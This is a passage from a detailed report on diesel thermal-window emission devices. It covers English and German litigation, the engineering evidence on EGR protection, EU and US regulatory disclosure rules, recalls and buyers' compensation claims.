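| Ford | 6 | 0 | 1 | None listed |
| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Ford's device is the control of its lean NOx trap. In her written summary, Cockerill also treats it as a defeat device on the owners' case, but it would not be one under the template approach. The press summary is therefore right about Ford only if the owners' full case succeeds. The counts for Renault and Nissan differ because her table and written summary are inconsistent about individual devices. She issued the judgment subject to corrections, so the final version may resolve the inconsistency.

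The results for thermal windows were mixed. The table marks the main air-temperature controls of Renault and Nissan as proved on the owners' case. The allegations about those of Mercedes, Ford and Peugeot-Citroën failed because the owners had not proved that the devices reduced the effectiveness of the emission controls. This does not show that the devices were harmless.

The oddest result is for the Mercedes coolant device, which is unlawful on Cockerill's narrow reading but would not have been found unlawful on the wider one, again because the owners had not proved that it reduced effectiveness. The only Mercedes device that the table marks as proved on the owners' case is a different one related to noise.

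The wider reading would have changed the outcome considerably. Constable noted the owners' submission that, under that reading, 12 of the 20 sample vehicles would have contained unlawful devices. Under the narrow reading, only two of the 38 devices in the table were unlawful.

### Appeals and the Mercedes damages trial

Cockerill agreed with the owners on one important point, that a buyer can sue a manufacturer for damages over an unlawful device. The law firm Clifford Chance called this a significant consolation in *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026). Cockerill rejected the owners' argument that such a device automatically breaches the sales contract.

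In *The diesel judgment* (2026), the clean-air campaign Mums for Lungs blamed the owners' defeat on the narrow definition. On 8 October 2026, the High Court refused the owners' lawyers permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). The owners' law firm, Leigh Day, then said in *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that it would ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission. No decision on that request had emerged by early December. Clifford Chance reported that in July, Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot-Citroën, were also considering appeals over the devices found unlawful.

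The manufacturers have asked for more than £120 million in interim legal costs, and the owners warned that their insurance might not cover the bill, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*.

The owners asked to postpone a trial on damages, due to begin on 26 October, until after any appeal. In August Constable agreed for the other lead manufacturers but refused for Mercedes, which wanted to go ahead. About 450,000 of the claimants are suing Mercedes, according to Brick Court Chambers (2026), whose barristers are involved in the case. According to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*, Mercedes has since told a London court that it owes them nothing because they suffered no loss.

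## Whether engines needed the protection claimed

The evidence supports reducing EGR gradually when the outside air is near freezing, at least in some engines, but gives much less support for reducing it at 10°C or 15°C. Laboratory studies confirm that EGR coolers foul but do not show that full EGR on a cool day soon breaks an engine. Ford and Peugeot-Citroën sold cars with the same basic EGR hardware as Mercedes but much lower temperature thresholds, and Mercedes later lowered its own by changing the software.

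### What the deposit experiments measured

EGR coolers foul quickly, but Hoard, Abarham and colleagues (2008), in *Diesel EGR Cooler Fouling*, reported that the deposits tend to stabilise, often after 50 to 200 hours of running. At an average of 40 km/h, that is 2,000 to 8,000 km, or roughly two to six months of driving at 15,000 km a year. The deposits often reduce the cooler's heat transfer by 20–30%. According to the paper, engine calibration can affect them but probably can't eliminate them as long as engines use cooled EGR.

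If deposits in the cooler level off, running full EGR on cold days may only make them reach that level sooner. That weakens the argument that every extra hour of EGR brings the engine closer to failure. But the researchers did not clearly understand why deposits stabilise, so deposits may keep building up in some cars, especially those used mainly for short winter trips.

A presentation from the U.S. Department of Energy (2011) called fouling a significant issue for meeting NOx standards, because deposits insulate the cooler and make EGR less effective. A manufacturer could therefore argue in good faith that using less EGR on cold days preserves more NOx control for warm ones. This argument supports protecting the cooler, but it doesn't show any danger to the engine or the driver.

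These experiments are a poor guide to the effect of outdoor temperature. In the presentation's experiment, researchers fouled 21 coolers while varying the gas flow, gas temperature, soot, unburnt fuel and coolant temperature, but not the outdoor air temperature. *The effect of engine operating conditions on exhaust gas recirculation cooler fouling*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes a similar experiment in which researchers measured the thickness of deposits in 20 identical coolers. Those measurements are useful for designing a cooler, but they do not show when an engine will stall.

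Of the five variables, coolant temperature is the closest to outdoor cold, and experiments on it conflict. In some, colder coolant led to more deposit. In another, lowering the coolant from 90°C to 25°C reduced the deposit's resistance to heat flow by up to 60%, and condensed water helped flake some of it off.

Once an engine is warm, its thermostat keeps the coolant at about the same temperature in any weather, so cold air mainly lengthens the warm-up. According to test data that Cockerill described, the coolant in the Euro 5 Mercedes E220 took 1,145 seconds of the 1,180-second NEDC to pass 80°C, even in a warm laboratory. So even without cold weather, the car ran EGR with fairly cool coolant for almost the whole approval test. Cold intake air could still cause condensation where it meets the exhaust, and a test of the cooler alone would miss this.

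These results are hard to apply to cars on the road for two further reasons. *The Effect of Exhaust Emission Conditions and Coolant Temperature on the Composition* (2023) reported that deposits from coolers used in the field were much denser than earlier studies had found. The manufacturers' most serious warnings were about valves sticking open, but these experiments studied coolers.

### Similar hardware, different thresholds

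If full EGR harmed engines below a particular temperature, similar engines should need similar thresholds. Six Euro 5 cars in the High Court case had the same basic system, which recirculated unfiltered exhaust through a cooler with a bypass and had no NOx after-treatment. Their thresholds varied widely:

| Euro 5 car | EGR reduced below | Approximate outside temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Citroën C4 Picasso, Peugeot 2008 | 5°C at the intake | 0°C |
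| Ford Focus | 5°C at the intake | 0°C |
| Ford Transit | 15°C at the intake | 10°C |
| Ford Fiesta | 18°C after the turbocharger | 11°C or lower |
| Mercedes E220 | 15°C outside, when exhaust bypassed the cooler | 15°C |

The last column uses a rule of thumb from the trial that intake air is about 5°C warmer than outside air. Ford's expert, Professor Millo, put the difference at 7°C or more for the Fiesta.

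The 5°C threshold has the best support. The Citroën, the Peugeot and the Focus shared the DV6 engine, and their software gradually reduced EGR as the intake temperature fell from 5°C to −10°C. Professor Martinez-Botas, an Imperial College engineer who gave evidence for the owners, agreed that these reductions in the Peugeot-Citroën cars were "intentional and necessary". His agreement is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's own assurance because he was the other side's expert. However, Ford and Peugeot-Citroën may have relied on the same development work for the shared engine, so the agreement between the two companies is not necessarily independent confirmation.

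The Focus also shows how well a car with this hardware could perform in the cold. In a laboratory NEDC at −5°C, it emitted 1.15 times the NOx limit, 46% more than in the warm test. The Fiesta emitted 2.4 times as much at 0°C as in its warm test, and the Transit about twice as much at 5°C. The Transit's absolute results are less reliable because it passed the warm test at one laboratory and failed it at another. Each test lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show whether keeping emissions lower would shorten the life of the Focus's valve.

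Sensor positions explain some of the variation in thresholds. Ford's C-Max and Fiesta had engines from the same family, but the software began reducing EGR at 5°C in the C-Max and at 18°C in the Fiesta. This difference is weaker evidence against Ford than it appears, because the Fiesta's sensor measured air after the turbocharger had heated it and before any cooler had cooled it. Mr Carder, the owners' expert on Ford, accepted that this air could be 10°C to 100°C warmer than the air outside. The Fiesta might therefore have kept full EGR on a freezing day when the engine was working hard.

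That excuse does not apply to the Mercedes threshold, because it referred to outside air. Cooler fouling does not easily explain the threshold either, because the software made this reduction only when the exhaust was already bypassing the cooler. Soot can still build up in the valve and the intake, but exhaust that bypasses the cooler stays hotter, so less of its vapour should condense.

The owners alleged that Mercedes used more EGR in equivalent American models because the EPA examined temperature-based reductions more strictly. Proof of this would be strong evidence against the European settings, but Cockerill made no general finding that it was true.

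### What changed after software updates

Mercedes lowered the E220's threshold to 0°C and also changed the software of its Euro 6 cars. The C220d's threshold went from an outside temperature of 10°C to a charge-air temperature of 5°C (charge air is air compressed by the turbocharger). The original GLC 350d reduced EGR when its charge air was below 10°C, or below 20°C at higher engine speeds. After the update, it no longer reduced EGR in the cold.

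The clearest measurements come from a Euro 6 Mercedes M-Class, whose updated software also did not reduce emission control in cold weather based on charge-air temperature. In a laboratory test at −5°C, its engine produced 1,326 mg/km of NOx before after-treatment with the original software and 486 mg/km with the updated software, a fall of 63%. The car's SCR system removed a similar share of the NOx in both runs, so most of the improvement came from the engine.

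Mr Day, the expert for Mercedes, said that the original software controlled unstable combustion in the cold. The M-Class result counts against that explanation, because the updated engine completed a cold test while producing far less NOx. However, this is only one car, and Mercedes may have changed the fuel injection as well as the EGR.

Not every update widened the window. Ford's update to its Euro 6 Transit narrowed it, so that EGR began to fall when the intake air cooled to 20°C rather than 15°C. The van also had SCR, which could treat some of the extra NOx, so Ford may have chosen to rely more on SCR and less on EGR.

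Another Ford update, 6.1M, allowed EGR to operate in a wider range of conditions. The owners said the update needed no new hardware, so Ford could have done the same for its Euro 5 cars. Cockerill called this a misuse of hindsight. A team of 15 to 20 people had spent 18 months to two years on the new calibration, with 20 test vehicles, and Ford could not transfer it to every engine.

That is a fair answer to the charge that Ford should have done this work earlier, but it does less to show that the engine needed protection. If an engine can safely use more EGR after two years of calibration work, the original limit at least partly reflected how much work the manufacturer had done. Cockerill herself used a later update against Mercedes. She said the removal of the E220's coolant device, without any apparent need for new technology, effectively disposed of the claim that the device had been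 necessary.

None of these measurements shows how long the updated engines lasted. That would require comparing EGR failures in updated cars with failures in cars of the same model, age and mileage that kept the old software. Even that comparison could be biased, because owners who had heard that an update might cause trouble could be quicker to report a fault. The test programme for the English trial could not answer the question, because it measured emissions from ageing sample vehicles over short runs.

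Manufacturers' own durability tests may leave the same gap. Carder criticised Ford for approving the settings of its lean NOx traps after a successful durability test "without fully investigating what the actual limits were". The same objection applies to thermal windows. If an engine survives 200,000 km with EGR reduced below 15°C, the test shows that the setting is safe, but not that a threshold of 5°C would have been dangerous.

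### What better hardware could have done

Every car in the table already had a cooler bypass, one of the simplest ways to limit deposits in the cooler during warm-up. Better coolers might also have helped. *The Aspects of Fouling on the Performance of Diesel Exhaust Gas Recirculation Coolers*, a University of Windsor study, compared several competing coolers of similar cost and size that Ford's research group had chosen. The researchers ran the same fouling test on each and recommended the most resistant design. This suggests that a manufacturer could gain some protection without paying much more. However, the study measured heat transfer and pressure loss, and did not test whether a better cooler would permit a lower temperature threshold.

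A larger change was to add a low-pressure EGR circuit, the second circuit for filtered exhaust. The Renault and Nissan vehicles in the trial had one even under Euro 5, so it was clearly possible to sell a car with one. But Martinez-Botas acknowledged that few Euro 5 cars used the technology, and Carder accepted that it would add development costs, complicate calibration and raise the price for the buyer.

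The cleaner circuit still needed limits in the cold because of the risk of ice. Nissan and Renault had this circuit and still used temperature-dependent controls. Their cars show that better hardware was available, but not that it would have allowed full EGR at every ordinary temperature.

SCR treats the NOx that remains when the software turns EGR down, rather than protecting the EGR system itself. A car with SCR could therefore use less EGR on a cold day to protect the valve and still have fairly clean exhaust. The catalyst has to warm up first, so SCR is less useful on short trips.

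Peugeot-Citroën calculated that its Euro 6 cars would need 0.55 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km to treat 288 mg/km of NOx, or about 8 litres a year for a car driven 15,000 km. The average Euro 5 car in the British road tests exceeded the limit by 955 mg/km. Treating that excess at the same rate would have taken about 27 litres a year. The amount of fluid was therefore not a great burden. The bigger obstacles were the cost of the equipment, the space for a tank and the lack of places to refill it. Some manufacturers chose lean NOx traps partly because they were cheaper to install.

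Cockerill held that Euro 5 manufacturers did not have to use SCR or low-pressure EGR. An alternative had to be mainstream and properly available, "not a footnote in an academic paper", and both technologies were still emerging when engineers settled the designs of these cars. Carder had listed some options but told the court, "I didn't think it was my job to design a new Ford vehicle." Cockerill also thought the owners had failed to explain how each alternative should have been calibrated or how much it would have cut NOx.

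Her finding rests on the legal meaning of "need" and on what the owners had proved, and it does not establish that the alternatives would have failed. Under the Court of Justice's stricter test, which excludes cost as a justification, the existence of Euro 5 cars with low-pressure EGR would be a much more serious problem for a manufacturer that had not used it.

### What the English trial decided about two thermal windows

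The experts at the trial gave a great deal of evidence but seldom a direct answer about engine damage. The Mercedes experts were a particular difficulty because Cockerill thought neither was sufficiently detached, though she preferred Day. Day worked for the engineering firm Ricardo and had helped manufacturers calibrate similar cars. The owners' expert, Mr Smithers, was a chemical engineer who had never calibrated an EGR system and had often acted for claimants. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group and Others*, a note for the Expert Witness Institute, Mosby (2026) reported that Cockerill criticised three experts in the case for failing to comply with their duties to the court.

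Day adjusted the laboratory results on the Mercedes thermal windows to allow for differences between the tests and the standard NEDC. Adjusted NOx was below twice the limit in 43 results (91%), and the four higher results all came from cold tests. Day accepted that the E220's air-temperature control had a material effect on NOx in its cold test, but said the effect was confined to the early part of the test.

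Cockerill found that normal use stops at 3°C, so she considered the cold tests less suitable for comparison. She relied on the other tests and held that the owners had not proved a reduction in effectiveness. She therefore never had to decide whether the E220 needed protection below 15°C. Warmer tests show little about how a car behaves at 5°C or 10°C, and emissions alone can't show whether its engine was at risk.

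Cockerill came closer to deciding whether the engine needed protection in the case of Peugeot-Citroën's Euro 6 cars, which switched to different fuel-injection settings when the outside air fell below about 7°C. The company said that the usual settings injected fuel later and could make the engine unstable in the cold. It also warned of deposits that could jam the EGR valve. Cockerill accepted that the company had done a good deal of research and that its limit was not unreasonable, but she was not persuaded that the risk justified switching at 7°C rather than 3°C, the lower end of her range of normal use.

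Those remarks were not necessary to her decision, and test results from the company and from regulators seemed to show little change in NOx on either side of 7°C. The remarks are still useful because they distinguish a sensible engineering choice from a proven need. An engineer may reasonably leave a safety margin of a few degrees, but to show that the engine needed it, the company would have had to present evidence of what happened without it.

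### Which thresholds look like protection

A gradual reduction that begins at about 0°C outside has reasonable support. The owners' expert accepted it for one widely used engine, it matches the range Toyota declared to the French commission, and combustion becomes harder to control in severe cold. The updated M-Class shows that this limit is not universal.

The evidence is mixed between 0°C and 10°C. Some designs may have needed to reduce EGR in that range, particularly early in a journey, but a manufacturer would need durability data for its own engine to prove it. Carder and Millo agreed that Ford's temperature ranges were reasonable and well known in the literature. Carder also said that more comprehensive testing would be needed to judge whether Ford had set them correctly, so their agreement supports adjusting EGR for temperature more than any specific values.

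The case for protection is weak above 10°C. The E220's original 15°C threshold is the least convincing, since Mercedes later lowered it to 0°C. Volkswagen's replacement software, by one account, cut EGR by only 15% at 8°C. A cut that small would hardly have made the engine safe if full EGR at that temperature had put it in immediate danger. It makes more sense as a way to slow the build-up of deposits and postpone repairs.

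Fuel economy and performance probably mattered too. In a 2012 presentation, a Mercedes manager named Arndt noted that emissions outside the test "are not limited", described the aims there as "minimum consumption, minimum particles and max Agility", and acknowledged that high NOx would result. Fewer particles can mean less fouling, so engine protection may have been part of the reason. But the presentation concerned driving outside the test in general and does not explain why any engineer chose 15°C.

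## Whether regulators could check and enforce the exception

Before September 2015, EU approval authorities hardly examined how carmakers used the engine-protection exception, so companies could decide for themselves that their devices qualified. After 2015, Germany's approval authority, the KBA, examined thermal windows but approved some of them because it read the exception generously. Poor scrutiny therefore explains most of what happened in the first period, while the exception's wording matters more in the second. The United States had a very similar exception, but manufacturers there had to list and justify every device, and the authorities could punish them for leaving one out.

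### What carmakers had to disclose before 2016

In principle, the authorities could have found thermal windows years earlier. Regulation 692/2008, which implemented the Euro 5 and Euro 6 rules, required makers of diesel cars to tell the approval authority how their EGR systems operated, including at low temperatures, and to describe any effect on emissions.

The duty was weak, though. An authority had to refuse approval if the manufacturer couldn't show that its NOx after-treatment warmed up quickly enough, but it didn't have to refuse if the manufacturer gave a vague answer about EGR, which was the only NOx control on many Euro 5 cars. Carmakers also didn't have to list every device that reduced emission control or explain why each one qualified for an exception. The EU's Euro VI rules did require truck makers to document such strategies, so legislators knew how to write such a requirement.

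The exception applies only if the need for a device is justified, but carmakers had no set occasion to present that justification. A company could conclude that its thermal window was lawful and say little about it. This probably explains the assurances that manufacturers gave the British authority in 2015.

The approval certificates did not fill the gap. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG & Ors* (2024), a High Court of Justice judgment by Constable on the legal effect of KBA decisions, quotes sample approvals for Mercedes cars in which the KBA certifies "the accuracy of the manufacturer's description" and confirms that the attached test results apply to the vehicle. An official who compares a description with a warm laboratory test will not notice software that acts only on cold days.

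The European Parliament's inquiry concluded in 2017 that no EU or national authority had searched for defeat devices before September 2015, although the Commission's own scientists had been reporting high diesel emissions on the road for years.

### Authorities that competed for approval work

A carmaker could choose which member state's authority to apply to. It paid that authority's fees, and it chose and paid the technical service, the private or public laboratory that ran the tests. If one authority asked difficult questions about EGR in winter, the carmaker could take its next model to another. The strict authority would lose the work, and cars approved by a more lenient one would still emit the extra NOx.

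These incentives were bad, but it is hard to show how much they mattered. A lack of engineers who could read engine software would produce much the same pattern. So would national loyalty, since large carmakers often sought approval from their home country's authority.

German and Italian authorities disagreed about the Fiat 500X. Germany found a defeat device in the car in May 2016, but Italy had approved the car, so only Italy could withdraw the approval or order the manufacturer to act across the EU. The Italian ministry accepted that the device protected the engine. The Commission tried to mediate, then opened infringement proceedings against Italy in May 2017 on the ground that Fiat Chrysler had not sufficiently justified the need for its controls.

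The Commission had already opened proceedings against Germany, the United Kingdom and five other countries in December 2016. It accused Germany, the UK, Spain and Luxembourg of failing to penalise Volkswagen although their laws allowed it, and Germany and the UK of withholding technical information gathered in their national investigations. The German government later told the Bundestag that it had imposed no fines on vehicle manufacturers in 2017. Public prosecutors imposed the large German fines. Volkswagen paid €1 billion in 2018 and Daimler €870 million in 2019, both for lapses in supervision.

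### What the KBA knew

The German government claimed that in autumn 2015 the KBA did not know about temperature-dependent controls. That is hard to reconcile with the 2008 rule requiring manufacturers to describe how EGR worked in the cold. Either the manufacturers had written very little, or the KBA had not followed up on what they wrote.

In a 2021 Mercedes case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice put some of the responsibility on the KBA. It reasoned that even if a manufacturer had left out necessary details of its thermal window, the KBA had a duty to investigate and should have asked for them. On this account, the regulator had the power to check but did not use it. The reasoning helped Mercedes, because the court would not infer intent to deceive from an incomplete application.

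By April 2016 the KBA's own tests and interviews had shown that thermal windows were common. It knew what Volkswagen's replacement software for the Golf Plus did and considered it legal, and on 20 June 2016 it certified that the software contained no unlawful defeat device.

The KBA checked the Volkswagen updates more closely than it had checked the original cars. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stand der Umrüstung von Dieselfahrzeugen mit nichtkonformer Abgasreinigung*, a technical service hired by the manufacturer tested each update first, and then technical services working for the KBA tested the vehicles again. But the general standard was whether the updated car still met every requirement relevant to type approval, which for NOx meant a test in a warm laboratory. The second round of testing could reveal a false result, but it could not show whether an engine needed less EGR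 at 12°C.

The government had taken an even more hands-off view of older recalls over faulty emission controls. It said in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fahrzeug-Rückrufe wegen mangelnder Abgasreinigung* that the law did not provide for official monitoring of these repairs and that the manufacturer was responsible for fixing the fault. The KBA helped by supplying the owners' addresses.

In the KBA's defence, no court had yet interpreted the exception in 2016. When the KBA adopted the manufacturers' reading of "damage", it chose the wider of two possible meanings, which also spared it a fight with the country's largest industry.

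### The American rule: list every device

US law distinguishes auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs) from defeat devices, a distinction EU law did not make. An AECD is any design element that senses temperature, speed or another parameter in order to adjust the emission controls. It is a defeat device only if it also reduces the controls' effectiveness in normal use and no exception applies. One exception covers AECDs needed to protect the vehicle, and as written it is slightly wider than the European version.

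The important difference is in the paperwork. An American application for a certificate has to include:

- a list of all AECDs in the vehicle
- the parameters that each one senses and controls
- a detailed justification for any AECD that makes the emission controls less effective
- the reason why it is not a defeat device.

The imagined Euro 5 car from earlier has software that halves EGR at 8°C. In Europe before 2016, its maker would only have had to answer a general question about EGR in the cold. In the United States, the maker would have to declare the threshold and defend it before selling the first car. If it left the threshold out, the EPA could act on the omission without first proving that the engine would have survived at full EGR, which is the hardest part of the case.

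The EPA had other advantages. It may test a car under any conditions that a driver could reasonably expect to meet, not only on the official cycle. It is also the only federal authority that certifies new cars, so a company can't choose a more lenient one, although California has its own approval process. Each EPA certificate covers a single model year, while a European approval has no yearly renewal that an authority could withhold. Volkswagen admitted to its test-recognition software in September 2015 only after the EPA and California made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained its cars' emissions on the road.

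### The 1998 truck engine settlements

American disclosure rules did not stop companies from cheating. In October 1998 the Justice Department and the EPA announced settlements with seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel and Volvo. (Cockerill counts six, possibly treating Mack and its parent company, Renault, as one.) Their engines met the NOx limit in the laboratory test, but when a truck cruised steadily on a motorway, software changed the fuel-injection timing, which saved fuel and raised NOx to as much as three times the limit. About 1.3 million engines had such software.

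Engine makers already had to describe their AECDs when they applied for certificates. The companies denied breaking the law. A congressional staff report of 2000, *Asleep at the Wheel*, blamed the EPA for failing to enforce its standards. Given the number of engines involved, it seems that for years nobody compared the descriptions with what trucks did on the road.

The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend far more on cleaner engines. The settlements also changed how the EPA checked their engines. That month it issued guidance on how to report and evaluate AECDs in computer-controlled engines. The companies accepted emissions limits that applied across a broad range of ordinary driving. They also funded work at West Virginia University on equipment for measuring trucks' emissions on the road. In 2013, researchers at the same university tested Volkswagen diesels on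 American roads and found the high emissions that led to Dieselgate in 2015, so in that sense the 1998 case helped to expose Volkswagen.

Later US on-road limits for truck engines exclude operation in low temperatures if the engine uses EGR. A formula based on the temperature and pressure in the intake manifold determines when the exclusion applies. This is a thermal window too, but regulators wrote it, published it and applied it to every manufacturer, so a company can't widen it to save fuel.

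### The 2017 case against Fiat Chrysler

In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight AECDs in about 104,000 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups with 3-litre diesel engines, from model years 2014 to 2016. Some resembled those that European investigators had found. One shut off EGR at motorway speeds, another reduced it according to a calculated engine temperature, and others limited SCR catalyst dosing.

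The EPA first said that Fiat Chrysler had not disclosed any of the eight, which was already a violation, and that the agency was still investigating whether they were defeat devices. The company then had to explain why each one was needed. The Justice Department sued in May 2017, alleging that at least some of them were unlawful.

The company settled in January 2019 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $305 million, or about $2,900 for each vehicle, and had to repair at least 85% of them. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy in 2022 and received penalties of about $300 million. In 2020 Daimler settled a similar case over about 250,000 Mercedes diesels with at least 16 undisclosed devices, and agreed to pay a civil penalty of $875 million.

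The EPA had certified the Fiat Chrysler vehicles for three model years before it objected. It found the devices after September 2015, when it told manufacturers that it would start testing cars in ways they could not predict. A disclosure list is only as complete as the company makes it, so someone has to drive the car outside the official test and ask about whatever the list doesn't explain. Disclosure did make the case quick to bring. The Justice Department filed its complaint while the European Commission was still questioning whether Fiat Chrysler's controls were necessary.

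This comparison supports the view that scrutiny mattered more than wording, because the American exception was worded no more strictly. But other differences between the two markets weaken the comparison. American NOx limits were much tighter, so many US diesels had SCR and depended less on EGR. Diesels were also a small part of the American car market, so strict enforcement cost the industry less and was less unpopular with drivers. Still, the Fiat Chrysler and Mercedes cases concerned companies that sold diesels on both continents, and no authority in Europe had demanded a comparable list from them.

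### EU reforms since 2016

In April 2016 the EU adopted a version of the American approach. Regulation 2016/646 requires the manufacturer to document its base emission strategy, which is how the controls normally work, and every auxiliary emission strategy, which replaces or modifies the base strategy under particular conditions. The documents must state what each auxiliary strategy changes and when it operates, so the manufacturer has to disclose any thermal window to the authority. Later amendments also require proof that, without the strategy, the engine would suffer sudden and irreparable damage that regular maintenance could not prevent.

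In at least one case, the KBA approved a vehicle before the explanation required by the new duty was due. The High Court of Justice noted that the authority extended a Mercedes approval on 2 September 2016 on condition that the company submit descriptions of its base and auxiliary strategies by 30 November, nearly three months later.

In January 2017 the Commission published guidance on assessing auxiliary strategies. The Commission recommended tests that depart from the official procedure, in the laboratory and on the road, and told authorities to make manufacturers prove that an exception applied. The guidance was not binding and could not change what the 2007 regulation meant for cars already sold, but it shows that a strict reading was available to authorities more than three years before the Court of Justice's first diesel ruling.

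Testing on public roads probably did more than either document to reduce the advantage of a thermal window. The road limit for a Euro 6 diesel was 168 mg/km of NOx, 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and it applied to new models from September 2017 and all new cars from September 2019. The rules define normal test temperatures as 0°C to 30°C (the lower end was 3°C at first) and allow higher emissions in a wider range, now −7°C to 35°C. A car that cuts its EGR at 12°C and has nothing else to remove the extra NOx may fail on an ordinary spring morning. Its manufacturer could still choose a warm day for the approval test, so the rule works best when somebody else repeats the test in winter.

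A new framework regulation, in force since September 2020, requires member states to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. It also allows the Commission to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt's annual market surveillance report, *Marktüberwachungsbericht 2023* (2024), recorded a further increase in the number of vehicles the agency tested.

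The Euro 7 ban on manipulation devices, as adopted, applies to new car models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. It covers vehicles that only appear to comply, which should make it harder to argue that a device is lawful because it passes the official test. But the cars in dispute remain subject to the 2007 wording for as long as people drive them.

### How an environmental group got the approvals into court

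If a regulator reads an exception too generously, the manufacturer has no reason to challenge the decision, and until 2022 it was doubtful whether anyone else in Germany could. Deutsche Umwelthilfe had the right to challenge certain environmental decisions, but German law did not clearly extend that right to vehicle approvals, and the government argued that the group could not sue over the Golf Plus.

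The Court of Justice rejected that position in November 2022. Nakanishi's *Introductory Note to Case C-873/19* explains the reasoning. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on environmental rights, requires its parties to give the public a way to challenge breaches of environmental law. A state may set criteria for which groups can sue, but it may not bar them from suing over whole areas of environmental law. German judges had to interpret national law consistently with this if they could, and otherwise disregard the part that conflicted.

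The case then returned to the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht (2023), the administrative court in Schleswig, which annulled the KBA's certificate for five engine versions of the Golf Plus on 20 February 2023. The KBA and Volkswagen both appealed, and each of the other approvals still needed its own decision. Clean Energy Wire's *Dieselgate scandal catches up with carmakers as VW loses “groundbreaking” lawsuit* reported Deutsche Umwelthilfe's overly hopeful view that the ruling applied directly to other manufacturers' cars with similar devices.

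The higher administrative court ruled against the KBA and Volkswagen on 25 September 2025. It found two unlawful EGR devices in the update and held that the KBA must promptly tell Volkswagen to make the cars comply with the law within a reasonable time, according to dpa-AFX's *OVG* (2025). The KBA had sided with Volkswagen throughout and maintained that the thermal window protected the engine from immediate danger.

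Even then the judgment was not final. The court refused permission for a further appeal, but the KBA and Volkswagen could challenge that refusal in the Federal Administrative Court. (AFP's *Volkswagen to take Dieselgate case to U.S. federal court* (2025) named the Federal Constitutional Court instead, which seems to be a mistake.) The whole dispute concerned one model with one engine:

| Date | Golf Plus case |
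|---|---|
| June 2016 | The KBA certifies the replacement software |
| November 2016 | Deutsche Umwelthilfe objects |
| 2018 | The group goes to court without having had an answer |
| September 2020 | The KBA rejects the objection |
| November 2022 | The Court of Justice rules that the group can sue |
| February 2023 | The administrative court annuls the certificate |
| September 2025 | The higher court dismisses both appeals |

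The KBA took nearly four years to answer the objection, and the courts took another five to reach the second judgment. According to dpa-AFX, the group is using the Golf Plus as a test case and has further suits pending over Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels from several manufacturers.

Deutsche Umwelthilfe has also had to fight for documents. It asked the KBA and the transport ministry for their decisions on defeat devices since January 2016, and for manufacturers' plans to correct them (Deutsche Umwelthilfe, 2023). *DUH begrüßt Linie des Verwaltungsgerichts Schleswig* reports that on 27 November 2026 the Schleswig court dismissed a suit by Mercedes to stop the KBA from releasing recall and approval decisions. The group had requested such decisions for more than 120 models. It noted that the same court had ruled for disclosure in a comparable case in April 2018. The strategy documents that manufacturers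 have filed since 2016 are also confidential, so outsiders still depend largely on road tests and leaked software to learn what an authority has accepted.

### How many cars were changed, and how long it took

The KBA was fairly quick to order a recall of cars with Volkswagen's test-recognition software in October 2015, but the repairs took longer. The recall covered about 8.5 million cars in the EU, 2.4 million of them in Germany, according to Volkswagen's *Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) decides on recall*. About a year later, the government told the Deutscher Bundestag that garages had updated around 300,000 cars, at most one in eight of those affected in Germany.

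By early 2020, more than four years after the scandal broke, the German total had reached about 5.3 million cars, by figures the government gave the Deutscher Bundestag:

| Manufacturer | Cars under a mandatory recall | Cars in a voluntary update |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Group | 2,635,000 | 1,165,000 |
| Daimler | 280,000 | 680,000 |
| BMW | 3,000 | 317,000 |
| Opel | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Renault and Dacia | 0 | 66,000 |
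| Fiat and Suzuki | 0 | 15,000 |

Roughly 1 million Volkswagen and Daimler cars were still waiting for an update, about 300,000 of them under mandatory recalls.

These figures overstate how far regulators enforced the limits of the exception. Most of the mandatory recalls concerned Volkswagen's test-recognition device, which nobody could defend as engine protection. About 2.3 million of the updates were voluntary, so they involved no finding that the old software was illegal. All of them came before the Court of Justice's rulings. The Golf Plus counts as a repaired car in such statistics, though two courts have since found the repair itself unlawful.

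Mandatory recalls didn't settle the dispute either. Mercedes appealed against each of the KBA's recall decisions, and the High Court of Justice reported that the appeals were still pending in November 2024. If an appeal succeeds, the recall decision is void from the beginning, even though garages will have changed the software long before.

The KBA now applies the July 2022 rulings itself. In October 2026 it was recalling Audi A4, A5, A6 and Q5 models with V6 diesel engines because their temperature-dependent EGR did not comply with the law or with those rulings, according to Autohaus' *Audi ruft alte V6-TDI-Modelle zurück*. Audi built these cars between July 2007 and August 2012. Autohaus' *Abgasskandal* reported that a recall of 9,882 Volkswagen Phaetons in Germany followed in November for the same reason.

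The authority has changed its position, but more than four years after the rulings it was still working through the models. The youngest of the recalled Audis was 14 years old. Many cars from those years must already have been scrapped or sold outside the EU, so the recall comes too late to reduce their NOx emissions.

### What buyers could recover

Buyers put pressure on manufacturers by suing them without waiting for the KBA to act. At first, German owners of cars with thermal windows mostly lost, because they had to show that the manufacturer had behaved unconscionably. On 21 March 2023, in case C-100/21, the Court of Justice held that the approval rules also protect individual buyers, and that they must be able to claim compensation for an unlawful device.

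Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this on 26 June 2023, ruling that buyers can claim compensation even if the manufacturer was only negligent. The buyer keeps the car and receives 5% to 15% of the purchase price, because a car that the authorities might take off the road was worth less than the buyer paid. In *Mehr Durchblick beim Thermofenster* (2023), PwC Deutschland expected the decision to help courts with their backlog and perhaps attract new claimants.

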